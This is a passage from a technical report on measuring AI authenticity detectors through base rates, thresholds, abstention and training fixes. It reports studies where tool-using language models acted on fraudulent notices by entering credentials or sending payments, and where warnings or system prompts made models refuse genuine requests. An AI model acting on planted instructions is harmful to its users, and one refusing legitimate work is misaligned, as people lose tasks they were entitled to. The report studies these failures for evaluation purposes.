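| Forged evidence accepted at trial | The opposing party | Possibly, if the forgery comes to light | Yes, and they have a strong reason to investigate |

Prominent people have the best chance of getting a wrong verdict corrected. AI or Not revised its verdict after a picture posted by a government became international news, and Google updated its detector after Full Fact investigated politicians' photographs. A freelance writer whose sample fails a client's check can't expect news coverage or a fact-checker's investigation.

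The evidence for these harms varies in quality. False verdicts on real war footage are well documented, as is people's use of them to dismiss that footage. The experiments provide good evidence that false claims of misinformation help politicians against written reports, but weaker evidence that they help against video. McGraw's lost contract is plausible but disputed. The fears that tribunals will discard genuine footage, or that people will stop believing anything, go beyond the evidence so far.

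The evidence on missed fakes is similarly uneven. Arup lost a definite sum of money, but we can't tell from a fabricated picture's millions of views how many people believed it. The same is true of a false accusation with 21 million views.

Complaint counts can't show whether rejecting genuine work or accepting fakes does more harm, because both errors often go unnoticed. A writer may never learn that a detector flagged their work, and someone who believes a fake has no reason to report it.

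## Setting the threshold from base rates and costs

A judge's discernment determines which combinations of detection rate and false alarm rate it can reach, but somebody still has to choose one. That choice depends on how common fakes are where the judge will be used and how much harm each kind of error does, neither of which a test of the judge can measure.

### The rule

If the judge answers "fake", the expected cost is the chance that the item is genuine multiplied by the cost of a false alarm. If it answers "genuine", the expected cost is the chance that the item is fake multiplied by the cost of a miss. The judge should give whichever answer has the lower expected cost.

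Before anyone looks at the item, the odds that it is fake are p ÷ (1 − p), where p is the base rate. The evidence multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the item were fake than if it were genuine. The judge should therefore answer "fake" when the likelihood ratio is greater than

β = [(1 − p) ÷ p] × [cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss]

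If half the items are fake and both errors are equally bad, β is 1 and the judge should answer "fake" whenever the evidence favors it. If fakes are rare, β is higher and the judge needs stronger evidence before it answers "fake".

When the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, the likelihood ratio at a distance x above the midpoint between them is e^(d'x). This reaches β at

c* = ln β ÷ d'

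which is the best value of c. A more discerning judge needs a smaller adjustment for the same base rate and costs, because β is divided among more discernment: its evidence is less often ambiguous.

### Ten thousand items, 200 of them fake

Suppose a judge with a d' of 3, about as discerning as GPT-5.6 Sol was on portraits, checks 10,000 items, of which 2 per cent are fake. The table gives its expected results at four thresholds.

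| c | When this is the best threshold | Fakes caught (of 200) | Genuine items rejected (of 9,800) | Total errors | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A miss costs 49 times as much as a false alarm | 187 | 655 | 668 | 22% |
| 0.53 | A miss costs 10 times as much | 167 | 208 | 241 | 45% |
| 1.30 | Both cost the same | 116 | 25 | 109 | 82% |
| 2.06 | A false alarm costs 10 times as much | 57 | 2 | 145 | 97% |

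Someone who accepted all 10,000 items would make 200 errors, and this very good judge makes more than three times as many with a neutral threshold. It misses only 7 per cent of the fakes and rejects only 7 per cent of the genuine items, but its errors add up because there are 49 genuine items for every fake.

If a missed fake and a false alarm do equal harm, the best threshold lets 84 fakes through, because catching more of them would add even more false alarms. A neutral threshold is right only if a missed fake does 49 times as much harm as a false alarm.

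### Precision

Precision, the share of "fake" verdicts that are correct, is pH ÷ [pH + (1 − p)F]. It depends on the base rate as well as the judge. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, gives the example of a detector that catches 95 per cent of AI essays and wrongly flags 5 per cent of human ones. If half the essays are by AI, 95 per cent of its flags are correct, but if only 1 per cent are, that share falls to about 16 per cent.

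*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) shows this with real data. A detector's precision averaged 95.5 per cent on two collections in which its targets made up 82 and 100 per cent of the items. On a third, where they made up 10.5 per cent, its precision was 18.3 per cent, compared with the 17.7 per cent the formula had predicted.

A judge can often raise its precision just by flagging less, so precision doesn't measure discernment. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested how well language models spot fabricated or seriously wrong references in scientific papers, and took 2 per cent as a realistic base rate. The precision and d' figures below follow from their detection and false alarm rates.

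| Model | Bad references caught | Valid references flagged | Precision at a 2% base rate | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 16% | 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 11% | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 3% | 0.8 |

Gemini has the highest precision, but Opus is more discerning. Under the bell-curve model, if Opus's threshold were set to flag only 5 per cent of valid references, it would still catch about three-quarters of the bad ones, compared with Gemini's 48 per cent.

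At its current threshold, using Opus is better than accepting every reference unchecked only if a missed bad reference does more than about eight times as much harm as a false alarm. That could easily be true if a false alarm takes an editor a few minutes to look up a paper. It is much less likely if the journal automatically rejects the submission.

### Estimating the base rate

The base rate can't be taken from a test's mix of items, because the tester chose that mix. The rate also varies widely between uses. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) suggests that 1 per cent is plausible for synthetic images in a general stream of content. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that about 24 per cent of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. They estimate 11.6 per cent for the most central websites, such as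 Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and 27.5 per cent for the least central, which are mostly small businesses, local organisations and personal sites.

Counting a judge's flags doesn't give the base rate either. In the 10,000-item example, the judge with a neutral threshold flags 8.4 per cent of the items, four times the true share of fakes. If the tester knows the judge's error rates, a correction is possible:

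base rate = (share flagged − F) ÷ (H − F)

Here that gives the correct answer of 2 per cent. But when fakes are rare, a small error in the assumed false alarm rate can change the estimate a lot. If the tester thought the rate was 7.5 per cent when it was really 6.7, the estimate would fall to about 1 per cent.

Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this correction. They estimated false alarms from web pages written before 2022, when there was very little AI text, and let the error rates differ by language, type of site and length of text. For a smaller stream, experts could instead check a random sample that includes items the judge accepted.

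The base rate will usually be uncertain, so it makes sense to calculate results for a range of values. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) does this for a defence that stops 90 per cent of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1 per cent of harmless interactions. The defence's precision is 47.6 per cent if 1 in 100 interactions is an attack, and 8.3 per cent if 1 in 1,000 is. The paper also points out that checking only high-value decisions can raise the base rate among the items checked, which improves precision without a better detector.

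### When suspicion is justified

Suspicion makes sense when fakes are common or dangerous, so a leaning toward "fake" is not always a fault. The rule gives the amount of suspicion that is justified. The next table shows the best threshold for the same judge at different base rates, with equal costs.

| Base rate | Best c | Fakes caught | Genuine items rejected | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | +1.30 | 58% | 0.3% | 82% |
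| 24% | +0.38 | 87% | 3% | 90% |
| 50% | 0 | 93% | 7% | 93% |
| 80% | −0.46 | 98% | 15% | 96% |

Where 80 per cent of the items are fake, the judge should favour answering "fake", even though it will reject 15 per cent of the genuine ones. It would make 498 errors in 10,000 items, compared with 668 at a neutral threshold. With the same threshold on the stream with 2 per cent fakes, it would reject about 1,470 genuine items to catch 195 fakes.

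High stakes can justify the same bias towards suspicion when fakes are rare. At a 2 per cent base rate, a c of −0.46 is best if a miss costs 196 times as much as a false alarm. Even more suspicion would be reasonable for a transfer as large as Arup's.

Heavy suspicion of disputed war footage is harder to justify. WITNESS's *Public Comment to OSB on the Role of Generative AI in Elections* (2026) reports that about a third of the cases submitted to its Deepfakes Rapid Response Force are authentic media wrongly called AI-generated, so at most about two-thirds are fake. If exactly two-thirds are fake and both errors do equal harm, the best c is −0.23. It rises to 0 if rejecting real footage does twice as much harm as accepting a fake.

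Leaning toward "genuine" can be just as reasonable. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 image detectors and chatbots. One commercial detector, TruthScan, had an AUC of 0.92, but at the standard threshold it caught only 35 per cent of the fakes while accepting all 21 real images. Deshmukh and colleagues describe this kind of threshold as miscalibrated, and it was much too high for their test, in which 79 of the 100 images were fake. It might be about right for a stream with few fakes, but 21 real images are too few to tell, because accepting all of them is consistent with a false alarm rate of up to about 13 per cent.

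The cost ratio is a judgment about harm that the person setting the threshold may not suffer. A platform that loses nothing when it rejects a stranger's genuine video has a reason to give false alarms little weight. Whoever sets the threshold should therefore state the cost ratio, so that the people affected can challenge it.

### Capping the false alarm rate

People who can't agree on a cost ratio may still agree on a maximum false positive rate. For example, a university might allow a detector to wrongly flag at most 1 in 200 honest essays, and then choose the detector that catches the most AI essays within that limit.

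Jabarian and Imas (2025) call such a limit a "policy cap" in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*. They used 1,992 human-written passages from before 2020, including news, reviews, résumés and extracts from novels, and had four language models write matching passages. For each cap, they adjusted each detector's threshold until its false alarm rate was at or close to the cap, then measured how much AI text it missed. This allows a fair comparison even though a score of 70 can mean different things on different detectors. The table gives their results for passages by Claude Opus 4.

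| Detector | AI passages missed at a 0.01% cap | At 0.5% | At 1% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 1.8% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| OriginalityAI | 51.3% | 23.0% | 13.7% | 0.8% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 100% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| RoBERTa (open source) | 100% | 99.7% | 99.5% | 96.8% |

GPTZero misses every AI passage when false positives are capped at 0.5 per cent, but almost none when the cap is 1 per cent. This is probably because it gave its highest score to about 14 of the human passages (0.7 per cent) as well as to most of the AI passages. No threshold could then separate them, so GPTZero could meet the stricter cap only by flagging nothing. The ranking also depends on the cap, with GPTZero ahead of OriginalityAI at 1 per cent but behind it at 5 per cent.

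The results for the strictest cap are less informative than they look, because a single false alarm among the 1,992 human passages gives a rate of 0.05 per cent, five times the cap. Pangram and OriginalityAI both had that rate.

Some newer studies also report detection at a fixed false alarm rate. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) uses rates of 1 and 0.1 per cent for text, and *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) uses 1 per cent for deepfakes.

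Every cap on false alarms implies a judgment about how harmful a miss is relative to a false alarm. In the 10,000-item example, a 1 per cent cap means catching 150 fakes and rejecting 98 genuine items, which is the best choice only if a miss is about four times as harmful as a false alarm. With a 0.1 per cent cap, the judge catches 93 fakes and rejects 10 genuine items, which is best if a false alarm is about 2.4 times as harmful as a miss. Anyone proposing a cap can use this calculation to check whether the cap matches their view of the harms.

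A threshold that meets the cap in a test may also fail on other material. *LAION-Mobile* (2026) tested image detectors on real smartphone photographs, setting each threshold where the detector made both kinds of error equally often on a reference set. When the reference fakes came from an old generator, several detectors flagged at most 11 per cent of the phone photos as fake. With thresholds refitted to modern fakes, the same detectors flagged between 17 and 91 per cent, and one of them, UnivFD, went from 0.2 to 39.1 per cent. The detectors needed lower thresholds to catch modern fakes, and so they flagged more genuine photos.

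The false alarm rate also depends on what counts as a false alarm. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) found that even Pangram had a high false alarm rate under some definitions of AI text. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, GPTZero's false alarm rate rose about tenfold when the researchers counted both "mixed" and less confident verdicts as flags. A cap should therefore specify which verdicts count.

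### Reporting a likelihood ratio

A judge can also report the strength of the evidence instead of a verdict, and leave the threshold to its users. Negroni, Wang and colleagues (2026) recommend this for forensic work in *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores*. The examiner reports a likelihood ratio, and the court decides how strong the evidence needs to be, given the other facts of the case and how harmful each kind of error would be.

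Suppose the judge with a d' of 3 examines an item whose evidence is one standard deviation above the midpoint. The likelihood ratio is e³, or about 20. In a stream with 2 per cent fakes, the item has about a 29 per cent chance of being fake. If half the items are fake, the chance is about 95 per cent. The evidence is the same in both cases, so users of either stream can combine the same likelihood ratio with their own base rate.

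Most detectors instead report a percentage, which users can easily misread. As Schnell explains, "98% AI-generated" might mean the probability that AI wrote the text, the proportion of sentences that look AI-written, or just a score the developers converted to a percentage. Even a true probability depends on the base rate the developers assumed. If they calibrated the detector on equal numbers of human and AI texts, 98 per cent corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 49. Where AI wrote only 2 per cent of texts, the same result means a 50 per cent chance that the text is by AI.

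To turn a score into a likelihood ratio, the developers collect scores for many known fakes and genuine items and estimate how the scores are distributed in each group. The ratio is how common the item's score is among the fakes, divided by how common it is among the genuine items. Negroni and colleagues warn that this works only if the known items resemble the item in the case. A ratio calculated from studio recordings could be badly wrong for a compressed phone call.

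The likelihood ratio also has to be for whether a recording is genuine or synthetic. Voice examiners often report one for whether two recordings are of the same speaker, and a good clone can score highly on that. In *Same Speaker, Not Human*, Malinka, Firc and colleagues (2026) had a practising forensic examiner compare Czech recordings with genuine samples of the same people. Four genuine recordings received ratios from 3.1 to 388. Two of the four recordings made entirely with the voice generator ElevenLabs received 32.7 and 14.9, and the examiner did not flag either as possibly synthetic, despite instructions to consider it. With only one examiner and four speakers, the study shows that this can happen but not how often. Malinka and colleagues recommend that an examiner use a deepfake detector's score only if someone has validated and calibrated the detector for similar recordings, and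 otherwise call the recording's origin inconclusive.

### Allowing "cannot tell"

A judge that must choose between "fake" and "genuine" has to guess when the evidence is weak. Malinka and colleagues also had two examiners classify 80 Czech sentences each as genuine or synthetic and rate their confidence. They made 46 errors between them, 44 of them with low confidence. A "cannot tell" option could have prevented nearly all the errors, though it would also have removed any correct answers they gave with low confidence.

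"Cannot tell" is often the honest answer. WITNESS's *New Global Benchmark Sets Standard for Truly Effective AI Detection* reports that 36 per cent of the cases its response force analysed gave no reliable result, for reasons such as poor media quality.

Withholding a verdict has a cost too, since someone must investigate the item or go without an answer. The earlier rule extends to this option, so the judge should say "cannot tell" when that has a lower expected cost than answering "fake" or "genuine". Suppose a miss and a false alarm each cost 1, and a referral to a human expert costs 0.1. The judge should then answer "fake" if the chance that the item is fake is above 90 per cent, "genuine" if it is below 10 per cent, and "cannot tell" in between.

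The table applies this to the 10,000 items and assumes that the expert is always right.

| Policy | Fakes missed | Genuine items rejected | Items referred | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best threshold with no referrals | 84 | 25 | 0 | 109 |
| Refer the doubtful items | 35 | 2 | 294 | 66 |
| Always "cannot tell" | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Always "fake" | 0 | 9,800 | 0 | 9,800 |
| Always "genuine" | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 |

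Referring about 3 per cent of the items to the expert cuts the total cost by roughly 40 per cent. No judge that always gives the same answer does well. If referrals were almost free, sending every item to the expert could be best, but then there would be little reason to use an AI judge.

A benchmark that leaves out withheld verdicts would reward a judge for avoiding hard items. For this judge, d' would rise from 3 to about 3.9 if the tester calculated it from only the items the judge answered, although the judge's evidence hadn't changed. Deshmukh and colleagues also leave withheld verdicts out of their scores, but they report each system's coverage, the share of items on which it gave a verdict, so readers can see how often it withheld one.

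A detector's results can improve solely because its coverage, the share of cases it decides automatically, has fallen. *Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors* (2026) describes a monitor that raises an alert when a detector may be unreliable. With the monitor, the share of fakes accepted without an alert fell below 1 per cent in every setting. The improvement came from lower coverage, so its value depends on how many alerts people can handle.

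When the costs are unknown, the tester can report coverage and score the withheld verdicts in more than one way. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger's own reference checker, for example, gave a verdict on 86 per cent of the references and caught 99.2 per cent of the bad ones among them. When they counted its withheld verdicts as "valid", it caught only 82 per cent.

They also rescore withheld verdicts as flags, so a model can't improve its precision by avoiding hard cases. Under that rule, a judge that always says "cannot tell" scores the same as one that always says "fake". Both catch every fake, reject every genuine item and have a d' of 0.

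## Checking whether a fix improves discernment or only adds suspicion

A developer whose judge misses too many fakes can add a warning to its instructions, show it labelled examples, change its settings or train it further. Any of these might help it catch more fakes, but so would telling it to answer "fake" more often. As with inoculation lessons for people, only a test that also scores the judge on genuine items can show whether it has become more discerning or just more suspicious.

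### The before-and-after test

The tester runs the judge on the same matched fakes and genuine items before and after the change, and calculates d' and c each time. Suppose a developer gives Judge C from the first section a warning about deepfakes. The table shows two possible results.

| | Fakes caught (of 100) | Genuine rejected (of 100) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 85 | 5 | 2.6 | +0.3 |
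| After: more suspicion | 95 | 15 | 2.6 | −0.3 |
| After: better discernment | 95 | 5 | 3.2 | 0 |

The judge catches ten more fakes in both results, but in the first, the warning only lowered its threshold for calling something fake. That may suit a user who needs to avoid missing fakes. But if the judge gives scores, the user could have got the same result by changing the threshold.

The test also needs a third run, with an unrelated message of about the same length in place of the warning. Any extra text can change a language model's answers, so the warning's effect is the difference between the run with the warning and the run with the unrelated message. If the fix is training, the equivalent control is the same amount of training on another task or with random labels.

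The test items must not appear in the warning or the training data, and near-copies can also distort the result. With 100 items of each kind, a change in d' of less than about 0.5 could easily be due to chance.

### Warnings and credibility ratings

In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues ran this kind of comparison on three language models. On a scale from 1 to 7, the models rated the credibility of 250 AI-written narratives and 250 pieces of genuine information based on guidance from public agencies. The researchers then repeated the test with different messages before the items. Some messages combined a short warning with examples of misinformation. The examples came from fact-checkers or from the researchers' own AI generators. A second AI model had accepted or rejected the generators' output based on how plausible it was and how likely it was to be shared.

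The table gives the AUC of the ratings and the change in c from the run with no message. A negative change means a shift toward "fake", as it has so far in this report. The paper uses the opposite sign.

| Message | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.755 | 0.672 | 0.726 |
| Unrelated | 0.679, −0.14 | 0.671, −0.28 | 0.710, −0.37 |
| Short warning | 0.816, −0.09 | 0.713, −0.14 | 0.750, −0.35 |
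| General advice to be sceptical | 0.789, 0.00 | 0.672, +0.04 | 0.821, −1.36 |
| Warning with fact-checked examples | 0.827, +0.02 | 0.675, +0.28 | 0.707, −0.04 |
| Warning with accepted AI examples | 0.683, −0.12 | 0.674, −0.31 | 0.759, −0.38 |
| Warning with rejected AI examples | 0.685, −0.23 | 0.667, −0.33 | 0.759, −0.34 |

On Llama, three of the messages moved c by 0.28 to 0.33 toward "fake" and changed the AUC by at most 0.005. One of the three was the message unrelated to misinformation. A developer who tested only the AI-written examples might have concluded that they made the model more careful, without learning that the unrelated message had almost the same effect.

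The accepted AI examples themselves probably had little effect on Gemma's discernment. Its AUC fell from 0.755 to 0.683 with the examples, but it fell about as much, to 0.679, with the unrelated control message. With the short warning, the AUC was 0.816, which is a larger improvement over the control than over the original 0.755.

Kanaan and colleagues conclude that most of the messages moved bias more than discrimination, but the result is less clear-cut than that suggests because AUC and c are on different scales. Converting each AUC to d' puts both changes in standard deviations. On that scale, bias moved more in ten of the 18 comparisons. These included nearly all the comparisons on Llama and GPT-OSS but none of the six on Gemma. For instance, the short warning raised Gemma's d' from about 1.0 to 1.3 and moved c by only 0.09.

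A message can also improve discernment and add suspicion at the same time. Advice to be sceptical gave GPT-OSS its highest AUC and by far its largest shift toward "fake", so a developer who used it would get a more discerning judge, but its threshold for answering "fake" might be much too low. Some of the smaller differences in AUC may be due to chance, because the significance test did not account for uncertainty in the baseline.

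A more basic problem with the ratings is that the AI narratives were often true, even though the generators had been asked for misleading content. Two annotators checked 150 of the accepted narratives and classed 114 as true, 28 as unverifiable, 8 as misleading and none as verifiably false. The second AI model had selected narratives that seemed credible and shareable, whether or not they were false.

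The AUCs therefore measure how well the models separated AI-written narratives from official guidance, but are weak evidence of whether the models could tell true from false. A message that lowered the ratings of the "misleading" items mostly made the models doubt true or unverifiable statements. The annotators often disagreed about which items were true and which were unverifiable, but they agreed completely on which were problematic.

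### Warnings and actions

For a second test, Kanaan and colleagues wrote 196 new false notices. Each asked the reader to do something, such as enter a password, make a payment or change an appointment, and each had a genuine counterpart from the same fictional organisation. Five models first rated a notice's credibility. A simulated user then asked them to carry out the request, with tools that let them submit forms, send payments, pass on messages or add calendar events.

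If not acting on a notice counts as a "fake" verdict, a harmful action on a false notice is a miss, and not acting on a genuine notice is a false alarm. The table shows results before and after a 44-word warning about fraudulent messages, with d' and c calculated from the paper's rates.

| Model | Harmful actions on false notices | Correct actions on genuine notices | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
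| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 29% → 7% | 89% → 48% | 1.8 → 1.4 | +0.3 → −0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% → 53% | 96% → 78% | 1.1 → 0.7 | +1.2 → +0.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72% → 52% | 99% → 92% | 1.7 → 1.3 | +1.4 → +0.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 83% → 79% | 99% → 97% | 1.3 → 1.0 | +1.6 → +1.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | 99% → 97% | 100% → 100% | 0.6 → 1.0 | +2.5 → +2.3 |

The warning cut Gemini's harmful actions by three-quarters, so it would look very effective in a test that used only false notices. But Gemini also stopped carrying out nearly half of the genuine requests it had handled correctly before, and its d' did not improve. Four of the models' d' appeared to fall, but each fall is small enough to be chance. The shifts in c for Gemini, Llama and the larger Gemma are too large to be chance. Qwen acted on almost everything, so its d' depends on a handful of notices.

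The warning could still be worthwhile. For every 100 false and 100 genuine notices, it prevented 22 harmful actions by Gemini but also 41 correct ones. When false and genuine notices are equally common, the warning is therefore worth using if a harmful action is at least 1.9 times as bad as a missed correct one. If only 2 per cent of notices were false, a harmful action would have to be about 91 times as bad.

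An unrelated message changed the rate of harmful actions by at most 4 percentage points in any model. The reduction therefore came from what the warning said, unlike many of the changes in the credibility ratings.

The warning improved the AUC of all five models' ratings of these notices, so a tester who looked only at ratings would have reported better discernment. But the ratings did not reliably predict what the models did. Without a warning, the models acted on 27 to 99 per cent of the false notices they had rated 3 or lower out of 7. Gemini refused every false request for credentials or payment, but acted on 48 per cent of the false notices about schedules, places and procedures, though it rated these 1.70 on average.

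Part of the reason is that the user had explicitly asked for the action. When the user forwarded the notice and asked the model to handle it as it thought best, harmful actions fell to 54 per cent of their earlier level, though correct actions fell by a similar proportion. Adding typical signs of a scam, such as spelling mistakes and urgent capitals, lowered the average rating by about one point but reduced harmful actions by only 4.8 percentage points.

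Asking for a rating itself reduced harmful actions. When the researchers left out that question, the rate of harmful actions rose by an average of 15 percentage points, and Gemini's rate went from 29 to 48 per cent. A tester should therefore run the judge the way people will use it. If an assistant will act on messages without first rating them, a test that asks for ratings will make it look safer than it is.

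### Instructions and labelled examples

Instructions have a similar effect on a related task, refusing unsafe requests. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models the same requests under eight kinds of system prompt (the standing instructions a developer sets). They counted refusing an unsafe request as a hit and refusing a safe one as a false alarm.

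Prompts that stressed refusal gave an average bias (c) of 0.30, compared with 0.55 for prompts that stressed answering, and c was lower with the refusal prompts in all 13 models. Average discernment (d') was 2.46 with the answering prompts and 2.25 with prompts that stressed evidence. These two gaps are about the same size, so the better-supported conclusion is that instructions change bias more predictably than they change discernment. More detailed instructions made the models more willing to refuse but did not reliably make them more discerning. The three most advanced models each judged only 28 to 30 requests, so their individual results are imprecise.

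Telling a model how common fakes are also acts mainly on its threshold, as Laubrock's experiments on German texts showed.

Labelled examples can do more, because they show the model which features go with which label. With 16 examples, half human and half AI, Laubrock found a reliable rise in d' in eight of 11 conditions on short chat messages and four of six on textbook summaries. Two examples hardly helped. Even with 16, some models ranked the chat messages in the wrong order, including the standard version of Gemma 3 4B, whose d' was −0.27.

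### Temperature

Temperature controls how randomly a language model chooses words. At a low temperature, the model nearly always picks the most probable word, and at a high temperature it picks less probable ones more often. Psychologists can shift people's thresholds by changing what they pay for hits and false alarms, and temperature might seem to work the same way, since it changes how the model responds without changing what it has learned.

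Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested this idea with three small models, which answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures from 0.1 to 2.0. He used the probability a model assigned to its own answer as the evidence, and used AUC to measure how well that probability separated correct answers from wrong ones. If temperature moved only the threshold, the AUC should have stayed within 0.016.

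Instead it rose by between 0.071 and 0.146 in all six combinations of model and question set, and c moved too. The probabilities of the right and wrong answers had become better separated, but the models hadn't become more knowledgeable. One of them answered 59.2 per cent of the questions in one set correctly at the lowest temperature and 33.6 per cent at the highest.

Cacioli explains that temperature changes the model's answers as well as its confidence in them. A person in a payoff experiment judges the same sights or sounds whatever the payment, but a model at a different temperature writes different answers and so judges different things. His c isn't comparable with the one used here, because the "signal" in his study is a correct answer by the model. The scoring program also missed many correct answers (30.1 per cent in a spot check), though this should have affected all temperatures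 alike.

An authenticity judge that gives one-word verdicts avoids that complication, since the photo or text stays the same. Even then, temperature mostly adds noise. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a chatbot has a 90 per cent chance of answering "fake" for each fake and a 20 per cent chance for each genuine item. At a temperature of 2, the chances become 75 and 33 per cent. Its d' falls from 2.1 to 1.1, while c only moves from −0.2 to −0.1. A chatbot that reasons before it answers may behave less predictably, because temperature also changes the reasoning. Adjusting the temperature is therefore unlikely to make a judge less suspicious.

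### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples, improved discernment more than the warnings did. Kanaan and colleagues trained two models to decline 249 false notices and act on 249 genuine ones. They tested the models on 204 real scams and false claims and 203 genuine requests. Llama's harmful actions fell from 78 to 27 per cent, and its correct actions fell from 97.5 to 96.6 per cent. The smaller Gemma's harmful actions fell from 87 to 16 per cent, but its correct actions also fell, from 97.5 to 84 per cent. Llama's d' rose from about 1.2 to 2.4, and Gemma's rose from 0.8 to 2.0.

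As a control, the researchers gave other copies of the two models the same amount of training on genuine notices only. This one-sided training taught these copies to act on nearly everything, including 97 and 99 per cent of the real attacks.

The protection was weaker when the test didn't ask for a credibility rating first. Without that rating, Llama still acted on 71 per cent of the attacks, and its results varied so much between training runs that the improvement over the control could be due to chance.

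Fine-tuning can also improve discernment on one kind of material and worsen it on another. Laubrock trained copies of a small model, OLMo 2 7B, all on the same 20,000 ordinary conversations. He also trained some copies on about 2,000 judgments of whether news texts were human or AI-written, with either correct or random labels. He trained others to judge whether a text was about politics, business or society.

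| Test material | d' with conversations only | d' with correct labels | d' with random labels | d' with the other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News similar to the training texts | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Local newspaper articles | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.06 | −0.19 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Short chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.21 | 0.04 |

The two controls rule out practice with the question or the answer format as the cause of the gains. But on chat messages, the correctly trained copies did worse than guessing, because the features that marked AI news didn't mark AI chat in the same way. A before-and-after test on news alone would not have revealed this failure.

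### Rewards that teach rejection

In reinforcement learning, a model answers many items, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. If the reward counts only caught fakes, the best strategy is to call everything fake. The table compares that reward with one that counts every correct verdict, and totals each over 100 fakes and 100 genuine items.

| | Reward for caught fakes only | Reward for every correct verdict |
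|---|---|---|
| A fake called "fake" | 1 | 1 |
| A fake called "genuine" | 0 | 0 |
| A genuine item called "fake" | 0 | 0 |
| A genuine item called "genuine" | 0 | 1 |
| **Total for always answering "fake"** | 100 | 100 |
| **Total for Judge C** | 85 | 180 |
| **Total for always answering "genuine"** | 0 | 100 |

The first reward gives nothing for answering "genuine", however strong the evidence that the item is genuine, so training would turn Judge C into Judge A. The second gives more on average for answering "fake" only when the item is more likely fake than genuine.

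The second reward works only if fake and genuine items carry equal total weight. With 180 fakes and 20 genuine items, a judge that always answered "fake" would earn 180 points, while Judge C would earn only 172. The developer can either balance the training set or give nine points for each genuine item accepted. *ThinkFake* (2025), which describes an image detector, uses a balanced set of 2,500 real and 2,500 fake images for reinforcement learning.

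A balanced reward removes the incentive to give one answer every time, but the trained model may still favour one answer heavily. *Skyra* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2025) trained a video detector with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for either error. The detector drifted toward answering "fake". It caught 99 per cent of AI videos, but its overall accuracy was only 76 per cent. Because the test had equal numbers of real and AI videos, it must have labelled about 47 per cent of the real ones fake.

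When Li and colleagues instead deducted 0.2 for each false alarm, the detector caught 88 per cent of the AI videos and rejected about 6 per cent of the real ones. The d' calculated from these rates rose only from 2.4 to 2.7, while c moved from −1.1 to +0.2, so most of the 15-point gain in accuracy came from a better threshold. In theory, the deduction should have had a small effect, because it raises the probability at which "fake" is the better answer only from 50 to about 55 per cent. They suggest that the original drift happened because the detector needs to find only one flaw to call a video fake but must rule out every flaw to call it real. The result couldn't be predicted from the payoffs alone, so the trained model needs testing on both real and fake items.

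Changing how a model reasons may also reduce false alarms. According to *FakeVLM-R1* (2026), adding a "critical thinking" strategy to an image detector's training restored its accuracy on real images to 95.9 per cent and brought its overall accuracy to 95.5 per cent.

### Fake-HR1, class by class

In *Fake-HR1*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report results for real and fake images separately, so we can check what each stage of training did. They first fine-tuned a general vision-language model on about 1.9 million examples, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts on real and fake images equally. The table shows results for the version that reasons before answering, with d' and c calculated from the two rates.

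| Stage | Fakes caught | Real images called fake | Overall accuracy | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.1% | 18.1% | 35.4% | −0.4 | +1.1 |
| After fine-tuning | 57.1% | 0.2% | 72.6% | 3.1 | +1.4 |
| After reinforcement learning | 81.2% | 5.6% | 86.0% | 2.5 | +0.4 |

Fine-tuning clearly improved discernment. The original model called real images fake twice as often as it called fake images fake. However, some of the gain may be specific to this test, because part of the training data came from the same collection as the test images.

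Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy by 13 percentage points, but there is no sign that it improved discernment further. The fall in d' doesn't prove that discernment got worse, because the fine-tuned model's score depends on very few false alarms. The evidence for fakes may also be more spread out than the evidence for real images. If it were about 1.9 times as spread out, a single detector could produce both of the last two rows just by moving its threshold. The version that answers without reasoning shows the same pattern, with fakes caught rising from 57 to 84 per cent and false alarms from zero to 8 per cent.

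The choice of training images may explain the shift toward answering "fake". Before reinforcement learning, Jiang and colleagues ran the fine-tuned model five times on each image and dropped the images it always got right. Since that model almost never rejected a real image in the test, this step probably removed most of the real images and left mainly fakes. Training would then have favoured answering "fake" even with an equal reward for both kinds of image.

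The shift was useful here because the fine-tuned model had answered "real" too often. But the reinforcement learning took about 40 hours on 32 specialised processors. Lowering the threshold on the fine-tuned model's probabilities for "real" and "fake" would have taken much less compute, so it would have made sense to try that first.

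## Testing the people who read the verdicts

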